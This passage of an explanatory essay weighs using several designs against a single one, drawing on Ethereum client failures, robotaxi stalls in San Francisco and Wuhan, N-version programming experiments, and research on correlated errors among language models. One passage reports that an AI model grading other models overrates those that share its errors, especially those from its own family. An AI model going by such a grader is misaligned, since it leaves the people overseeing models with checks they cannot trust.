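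A client that gives wrong answers is more dangerous than one that goes offline, because it could finalise an invalid version of the ledger if more than two-thirds of the network ran it. None of the estimates for Lighthouse alone reaches that level, though Offchain Labs calls 56 per cent dangerously close. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists important bugs from the fifteen months around the upgrade in all eleven clients it covers, including Lighthouse. Most of these bugs never stopped the network, but they give no reason to think that the most popular client is immune.

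In the first week of January 2025, Lighthouse accounted for 26 per cent of slots and Prysm for 28 per cent. Both were below the limit, so the network could have survived the loss of either client. During the year the number of clients did not fall, but Lighthouse's share rose and Prysm's fell by half, and the network could no longer survive the loss of Lighthouse. Offchain Labs partly blames the December fault for users leaving Prysm. Data Always saw no meaningful increase in Lighthouse's use in the two weeks after the fault, so most of the shift probably came earlier.

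Some owners spread a single validator over several machines, which can run different clients so that the validator keeps voting if one client fails. Data Always examined 5,000 slots whose validators had announced such an arrangement. In 38 per cent of the slots with data, only one client was visible, which suggests that the machines added redundancy but all ran the same client.

### When separate clients share a trigger

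In May 2023 Ethereum's clients failed together. On 11 May participation fell to 40 per cent and the network stopped finalising for four epochs. The next day participation fell to 30.7 per cent, the lowest the network had recorded until then, and finalising stopped for nine epochs, or almost an hour.

The drop was too large to have come from Prysm's third of the network alone. Some clients, including Lighthouse, send votes for old blocks when their execution client stops responding, and a burst of these votes triggered the drop. The votes were valid, but Prysm and another client, Teku, had to rebuild old states to check them, and both ran out of capacity. Offchain Labs suspects that Lighthouse may have been the only client not vulnerable. Different teams had written Prysm and Teku with different code, but both clients handled old votes in a similar way, so they shared this fault.

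The Lighthouse client stayed up because it dropped the troublesome votes. That was the better choice that day, but Offchain Labs notes that it could have caused trouble if the network had split into rival versions of the ledger. Prysm kept track of many versions to cope with such a split. Neither client was best in all conditions, and the network recovered without anyone's intervention partly because some validators were running Lighthouse.

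The cost of crossing the threshold was modest. Offchain Labs estimates 28 ETH in penalties and at least 55 ETH in missed revenue over the two days, and users noticed little. The December 2025 fault never interrupted finality, but it cost validators more than four times as much because it lasted longer. A short lapse in finality is therefore a mild form of collapse. The case for variety depends on harm growing faster than the number of failed components, and any evidence of that has to come from longer failures.

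On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade named Pectra on Holesky, a test network where they rehearse Ethereum upgrades before releasing them on the main network, where real money is at stake. Validators' deposits go to an address that differs between networks, and three of the five teams that write execution clients had not set the correct one for Holesky, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. Their clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block. The other two, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025).

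More than two-thirds of the network ran one of the three faulty clients and so voted for the invalid block. The teams found the mistake within an hour and soon corrected it, but the votes remained. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes the effect on Lighthouse, whose code had not caused the error. Lighthouse follows the version of the ledger with the most votes, so its users got stuck on the invalid one. Without finality, their machines could not discard old data. Disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and many machines ran out of memory and crashed. Four days after the upgrade, EthStaker was still asking validators to come back online and to remove the safeguard that stops them from voting for conflicting versions of the ledger.

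The failure on the Holesky test network supports the claim that harm can grow disproportionately, because the failure of one large group disabled components that had no fault of their own. It also shows how much a common cause can reduce the benefit of variety. The network had five execution clients, which is a lot of variety, but one wrong setting made three of them behave as a single class with a supermajority.

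### Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

A driverless taxi company usually runs the same driving software in every vehicle and manages them all from one control centre. Waymo's San Francisco fleet worked this way on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it had fewer vehicles on the road, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger power cut, the vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a burst and a backlog formed.

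In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours passed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the remote staff could handle them, and some vehicles waited at intersections. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per vehicle. In over 96 per cent of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

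SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo vehicles blocked public transport. A stalled vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that the true number of incidents was probably higher, because its staff put their core duties ahead of keeping records. It also warns that the effects of the vehicles are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

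The vehicles shared a rule and a limited pool of people to answer their requests. They did not all stop at once, as in the delivery example. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026. A pool like this can keep up until requests exceed its capacity, then fall behind quickly. Suppose that operators can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most vehicles wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, an increase of about 43%, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a vehicle that makes a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer, long enough to block a street.

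A second operator's vehicles would have helped only if they had handled dark traffic signals differently. If they too had waited for a remote worker, the same power cut could have overwhelmed both companies, much as one burst of old votes overwhelmed both Prysm and Teku. Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's gives figures for another driverless fleet of similar size in the blackout, so we can't tell whether a second operator would have helped.

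The delivery example also understates the harm a stopped vehicle can do, because it counts only missed deliveries. In San Francisco, stopped vehicles stood in the road, and a single one was enough to hold up an ambulance. Each stopped vehicle adds harm of this kind separately, so variety could reduce only the harm from overload, such as the long waits and the suspension of the whole service.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had something closer to a sudden shared fault in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Its vehicles began stopping in the road at 8.57 p.m., some of them on an expressway. A police officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that Apollo Go has more than 1,000 vehicles in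 the city, so perhaps a tenth of them are known to have stopped, though the police figure is a minimum.

During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, an automated message in one vehicle gave the cause as a "network issue". In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says the vehicles had more likely lost contact with the company's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Baidu had not explained the failure when the article appeared, so this is an outsider's inference. If Zhu is right, vehicles of a different model, with different driving software, would also have stopped, provided they relied on the same link and were programmed to halt when it failed.

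## Do components that are built separately fail separately?

Using several designs protects a system only if the designs fail on different occasions. Designs built by separate teams can still fail together, though people usually expect them not to. Ethereum's Prysm and Teku clients, built by separate teams, both ran out of capacity handling the same votes in May 2023. Researchers have measured how often this happens, first in conventional software and more recently in AI models.

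### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming introduces variety into software by having several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the method to 1978. Some systems run only two versions and treat any disagreement as a warning. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden, for example, turned red if two programs gave different results.

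Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the vote would compensate for individual failures. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. This argument for sub-optimal components works only if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs.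 Each program produced 241 results per input, and any discrepancy from a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the chance of eight or more programs failing on any one of the million inputs would have been about one in 5,000, even if every program had failed on a full 1 per cent of inputs. Knight and Leveson's statistical test firmly rejected independence.

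Despite that result, the extra versions were still useful. Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable their versions would have been in groups of three that decide by majority. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some groups were considerably worse than some single versions. That figure may not apply to industry, because Knight and Leveson's programmers were students, most of whom had only a few months' work experience. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version caught about 70 per cent of the first version's failures. In every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions.

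### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a mathematical theory of coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. It explains how programs written by people who never influence each other can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

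Suppose that nine inputs in ten are easy and every program handles them correctly. On the remaining tenth, each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing, whatever the other programs do. Then

- chance that one program fails = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- chance that two programs both fail = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001

If the two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be 0.01², or 0.0001. The true chance is ten times as high because a failure by the first program shows that the input is hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

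An input's difficulty is the fraction of all possible programs that would fail on it. The chance that two programs from the same process both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and two fail together on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times the rate that independence would give.

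Engineers have a strong motive to assume independence anyway, because demonstrating a low failure rate takes a lot of testing. To be 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, they need to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 4.6 million. If failures were independent, engineers could count two versions that had each passed the shorter test as a one-in-a-million system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of critical aircraft software.

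### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs built by the same process, so that what is hard for one team is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that both programs fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when one method's programs tend to do well where the other's do badly. The pair then fails together less often than two independent programs would.

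Suppose a port vehicle runs two programs for detecting obstacles and stops if either detects something. Half the obstacles appear by day and half at night. Programs written by method A are better overall, but those written by method B are better at night.

| Method | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 0.1% | 1.55% |

Two programs written separately by method A both miss about one obstacle in 5,500, nearly always at night. A method A program and a method B program both miss about one in 41,000. If that mixed pair failed independently, both would miss about one in 6,500. On its own, the method B program misses 50% more obstacles than a method A program, but replacing one of the two method A programs with it makes joint misses seven times rarer. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the two best methods can make a worse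 pair than two inferior ones whose weaknesses differ more.

Littlewood and Miller doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They found a positive correlation in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because it is likely to be smaller than the variance from using one method twice. If one correct version out of five is enough and three equally good methods are available, then under their theory splitting the versions two, two and one is better than splitting them three, one and one.

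The theory gives no such simple rule for majority votes, and voting can do harm. Suppose that 60 per cent of programs would fail on a certain hard input. The chance that at least two of three separately written programs fail on it is then 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single program. Voting makes the more common result more likely, so it helps only on inputs that most programs get right.

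Interest in N-version programming faded outside safety-critical work, partly because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made programs cheap to write. That makes it important to know how often the models fail together.

### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

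*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 language models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it takes the questions both got wrong and counts how often they picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Rate if they guessed among the wrong answers |
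|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than they would have by guessing, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM. Unlike this measure, Knight and Leveson's recorded only whether programs failed on the same input, not whether their answers matched. Matching wrong answers are worse for a system that relies on comparing its components, because the components appear to confirm each other, whereas different wrong answers would show that something is wrong.

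Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of two models are associated with agreement on errors. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The estimate rose to about 74 per cent when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer added only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about five points, a shared developer about seven, and a shared base architecture (the underlying model design) about eight. A buyer who chooses the most accurate model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

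Models with different names can also be closely alike. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The models belong to one class for the faults that these questions reveal.

The third dataset came from hiring. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a labour market. In one simulation, up to 20 firms each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

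In another simulation, Kim and colleagues compared the firms' hires with human ratings of the applicants. Among firms using language models, results were worst when they all used the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of hiring would suggest. Results were best when each firm used a recent model from one of several companies. These models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

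Shared errors also weaken checking, because a component is least likely to catch another's errors when it makes the same ones. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company or family.

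### How many independent components is a group worth?

A system's nominal number of components says little about its variety if their errors are correlated. Statisticians can convert it into an effective number, which is how many independent components would give equally dependable results when averaged. For N equally accurate components, where every pair has error correlation ρ, the effective number is

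N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from equating the variances of two averages. If each component's error has variance V, the average error of M independent components has variance V / M, because their errors partly cancel out. The average error of N correlated components has variance V × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N, because the part of the error they share does not cancel. Solving for M gives the effective number of components, which is N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, however many components the system has.

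In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a simulated prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares in the answers they think are right, and the price serves as the group's estimate. The traders here were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each started with $100 and bet on 50 questions with two possible answers each. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right on 67.6 per cent of questions and a single copy on 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy stayed roughly level as the researchers increased the number of copies from five to 40.

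They also compared four small models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. The table shows the formula's results for rounded values.

| Number of components | Different models (ρ = 0.4) | Copies of one model (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 1.43 |

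By this measure, two different models, with one copy of each, are worth as much as 1,000 copies of a single model. But if every pair of models had a correlation of 0.4, even 1,000 different models would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

The effective number describes the accuracy of an average, so it doesn't directly give the chance of collapse. If two components each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the first. Two designs that each fail in 2 per cent of years would both fail in 0.04 per cent of years if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.4, they would both fail in 0.82 per cent, about 20 times as often. A correlation low enough for variety to still improve an average can therefore remove most of the protection against rare joint failures.

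### Training that makes copies more alike

Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to one stage of training. Developers usually finish a language model by training it to favour the answers that people, or another model, prefer. The researchers compared versions of the model Tulu 3 from just before and just after this stage, which in this case used direct preference optimisation.

| Size of model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
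|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The training improved each copy but also made the copies' errors more alike. For the larger model, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters before training and 1.3 after. Begin and colleagues suggest that preference training concentrates a model's answers on those it has learned are preferred, so separate runs more often give the same answer.

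More random sampling partly reverses this. Language models choose each word with some randomness, which users can adjust through a setting called temperature. When the researchers raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71.2 to 69.3 per cent. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but the extra variety came from making each copy worse, and accuracy dropped to 61.9 per cent.

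These figures depend heavily on the test. Its questions come from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions. Every model has read the same misconceptions, which may raise the correlation. The models were also small and mostly dated from 2024. The rise in correlation during preference training is better evidence than the value of 1.4, because it appeared in models of two sizes and in a separate pair of models from Princeton.

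### Forecasting errors on Metaculus

Larger commercial models may have even more closely correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three competing companies, to estimate probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro notes that correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

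This measure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because both errors in a pair include the same unpredictable outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50 per cent was the best possible forecast. The comparison with people is also rough, since the human range comes from earlier research and not from the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

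Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict. They had, but movement towards the true outcome could explain the shift, and Spiro detected no further influence from the models. The test was weak, with only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

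Before ChatGPT, the community's errors already correlated with the models' errors at 0.87 across five subject areas. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, but five subject areas are too few to establish this. If it is true, a person who checks an AI forecast may be prone to some of the same errors, even if they have never consulted a model.

### How much agreement is only difficulty?

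In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what such correlations prove. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. For their baseline, Kim and colleagues assumed that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong answer. But some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more plausible, so models could agree often without having anything unusual in common.

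Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each possible answer to each question, then predicts how often two models should agree if nothing else links their answers. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but did not disappear.

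The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably have much of their design and training in common. As the researchers added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike. This happens because the method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' answers. If every model in the sample has the same weakness, the method counts the questions that expose it as hard, and the shared weakness disappears from the results. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to detect as it becomes more complete. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

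The objection matters less to a designer than to someone who wants to know why models agree. Eckhardt and Lee used differences in difficulty to explain coincident failures, and those failures still happen. Eight programs failing on the same hard input harms the system as much as if all eight contained the same bug. Knight and Leveson's rejection of independence therefore stands, and so do the raw rates of agreement measured by Kim et al. and Begin et al., at least for inputs like the ones they used.

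The objection does weaken explanations of that agreement. On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models are independent after accounting for difficulty, or so similar that the method misses what they have in common. The finding that more accurate models have more correlated errors is also open to doubt. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although more accurate models may prefer those that are closer to correct.

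Two findings about causes are more reliable. Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models on Hugging Face that tended to match the models' developers and families, rather than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They conclude that some real monoculture exists there. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 for copies of one model, but only 0.40 for different models. This comparison is also fairly reliable because all the models faced the same kind of questions, so difficult questions alone would not explain the difference.

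Faulty test questions can also make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the test that also supplied the Hugging Face questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but they make up a growing share of apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

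More recent results still show strong agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time. One test in one field can't establish a trend, and tempting wrong answers may account for much of the agreement.

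### The limits of training models to err separately

Cohen and colleagues studied training several models on the same data with fresh random choices. This approach can reduce only the shared errors that come from those choices. If an error comes from the data, every run will tend to repeat it.

For the first kind of error, let q be the chance that a single run gets a particular case wrong. Let s be the chance that the method's answer to that case changes when it trains on a fresh set of data with the same random choices. If q is below one half, then for most sets of data the chance that all k models get the case wrong is at most

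(2q + √s)^k

If q is 5 per cent and s is 1 per cent, the limit for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, for at least 90 per cent of possible data sets. A method with a low s gives similar answers when the data change, so its remaining errors come mostly from its random choices, which a new run can replace.

Cohen and colleagues show that the amount of data needed for that stability grows roughly with 1/s², which is 10,000 when s is 1 per cent. Giving each model separate data is usually more efficient, unless the developer needs stability for some other reason. If each of k models trains on its own full-sized set, the chance that all of them get the case wrong is q^k.

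Adding more models cannot make up for missing data, such as when a lender's records happen to include nobody from a small group of creditworthy people. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the group and the lender has 1,000 records, the chance that the group is missing is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records, and 0.1 per cent takes about 6,900. Each tenfold reduction requires the same number of additional records, about 2,300, which is why Cohen and colleagues' lower limit on data contains a logarithm.

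A developer who cannot get more data can still split what is available and train two models on separate halves. Each will generally be less accurate than one model trained on everything. But Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for learning problems where some available rule fits every case perfectly. In the worst case, the two models both err on the same case less often than a single model trained on all the data errs, and this advantage grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

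## What does variety cost in performance, money and upkeep?

A developer who trains two models on separate halves of the data usually gives up some of each model's accuracy. That lost performance is one part of the cost of variety. The other part is the money and effort that several classes take beyond what a single class would. With performance expressed in money,

cost of variety = (U − M) + E

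U is the normal performance of the best uniform system, M is the normal performance of the mixed system, and E is the extra cost of building, certifying, training for, supplying and connecting several classes. Normal performance excludes collapses because preventing them is the benefit that a designer weighs against the lost performance and extra cost.

In the city with 300 delivery vehicles, suppose a vehicle of design A makes 50 deliveries a day, one of design B makes 46 and one of design C makes 44. With 100 of each, the fleet makes 14,000 deliveries a day, while 300 vehicles of design A would make 15,000. If each delivery earns a dollar, the mixed fleet earns $365,000 less a year. If designs B and C also add $500,000 a year in approvals, training, spares and software, variety costs $865,000 a year.

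If all three designs are equally fault-prone, a fleet with 120 vehicles of A, 120 of B and 60 of C is as safe from collapse as one with 100 of each. It makes 14,160 deliveries a day, which recovers about $58,000 a year. The change barely reduces the $500,000, because 60 vehicles need a safety approval, a manual and a stock of parts just as 100 do. A very small class is therefore rarely worth having when each class is expensive to set up. Belgaid's formula for fertiliser models has no fixed cost of this kind, so under it a second model can be worthwhile even for a handful of farms.

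### Building, certifying, supplying and connecting

Coding costs rise in proportion to the number of versions, but some other software costs grow more slowly. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a project specifies its requirements only once, although it must write them more carefully because any ambiguity can make the versions disagree. A backup version may also be cheaper than the main one if it doesn't need all the same functions.

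Certification is harder to share because demonstrating a low failure rate takes so much testing. Engineers tested the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England on about 46,000 demands, enough to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. They would have to repeat the test to make the same claim for a second program on its own.

Developers can save some of this money by testing the versions against each other. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project in which engineers ran different reactor-protection programs on the same inputs and investigated every disagreement, which exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. On the missile-interceptor programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the method found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more labour-intensive methods found.

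Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used several versions of the flight-control software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing's reason was that the separation would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would share.

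Connecting the versions is difficult when a problem has more than one right answer. In Bishop's example, two trains approach the same stretch of track and a signalling system may let either go first. Two correct programs can choose different trains, so they have to agree before the system sets a signal. Wherever they have to agree, the programs must calculate some of the same things in the same order, which may make them more alike.

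*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models a driverless car with three different driving programs and a voter that looks for two similar outputs. On an ordinary journey, the three outputs may all disagree even when no program has a fault. The voter then produces no output, and the car carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The manoeuvre delays the passenger, and in the model it has some chance of ending badly.

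Variety makes upkeep more expensive because spare parts can no longer be pooled across the whole fleet. Suppose a city's fleet has a single design and breaks nine motors in an average month, at random. A stock of 15 spare motors is enough in 98 per cent of months. With three designs that each break three motors a month on average, the city needs about seven spares of each, or 21 in all, and at least one stock still runs out in 3 or 4 per cent of months. Mechanics are also harder to pool, because either they all learn all three designs or the city divides them into groups that can't cover for each other. Each design also has its own security flaws to patch, which in some systems makes variety more dangerous than using a single design.

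### Three ordinary programs or one good one?

An owner who can afford three programs could instead spend the money on making one program better. Hatton argued in 1997 that the three programs are the better purchase, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) set out and tested his argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. Hatton compared three versions of ordinary quality, which decide by majority vote, with one state-of-the-art version that takes as much effort as all three. He accepted that separate versions make some of the same errors, but held that the vote would still remove more failures than the extra effort on a single version could, and that this advantage grows as the reliability target rises.

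Among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, an average program failed on 698 inputs in a million and an average group of three on 37, so a single program would have to be 19 times as reliable as the average one to match a group. If the programs had all failed independently and at the average rate, a group would have failed on about 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.000698²), about 480 times less often than a single program. Correlated errors removed most of that gain. Hatton's case depends on the same money improving a single program's reliability by less than the remaining factor of 19.

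Variety may well be worth its cost, because debugging a single version has diminishing returns. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults takes a great deal of testing and barely improves reliability.

Hatton's claim that the advantage grows with quality is less certain. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time and recalculated the averages.

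| Worst programs removed | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, group of three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 |

The ratio dips and then rises, broadly as Hatton expected. Another experiment gave the opposite result. Its 20 programs ran under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Where single programs failed on 6,387 inputs in a million, a group of three was 64 times better, but where they failed on only 38 in a million, it was just 2.1 times better. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to test Hatton's claim. They conclude that better programs may have either more or less correlated failures, and that nobody can tell in advance which. A project therefore can't rely on three versions being the better purchase.

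In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, the average program failed 387 times and the average group of three failed 131 times. This supports only part of Hatton's claim, although Ron and colleagues say that it confirms the claim. They compared groups with an average program, while Hatton compared them with a program that had received the whole budget.

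Much of the measured gain was available from cheaper testing. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the total, and without it the average for single programs falls to about 173 failures. That program failed on about 1 per cent of inputs, so another 500 random tests would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing it, provided that the testers knew the right answers. Shape of Code gives the falling cost of writing code as a reason to try several versions again, but the saving also leaves more money for testing a single version.

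The results also show how often voting worked because most members of a group were faultless, and how often it worked because the members' faults differed. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Any group of three with at least two of these must have a perfect record, and 10,296 of the 17,296 possible groups, or 60 per cent, met that condition. The other 1,548 groups with perfect records, or 9 per cent of the total, had two or three faulty members but never failed because no two of those members failed on the same input.

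Bishop derived a formula for the first benefit. If a fraction p of programs has no faults, the chance that at least two in a group of three have none is p²(3 − 2p). When p is 50 per cent, the group is no more likely to be safe than a single program. When p is 90 per cent, the risk falls from 10 per cent for a single program to 2.8 per cent for the group, and at 99 per cent it falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The formula covers the worst case, in which any two faulty programs share a fault, so it understates the benefit where faults differ. Voting still adds most when each program is already good, so a designer who accepts sub-optimal versions must still avoid poor ones.

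### Copies of the best AI model or a mixed team?

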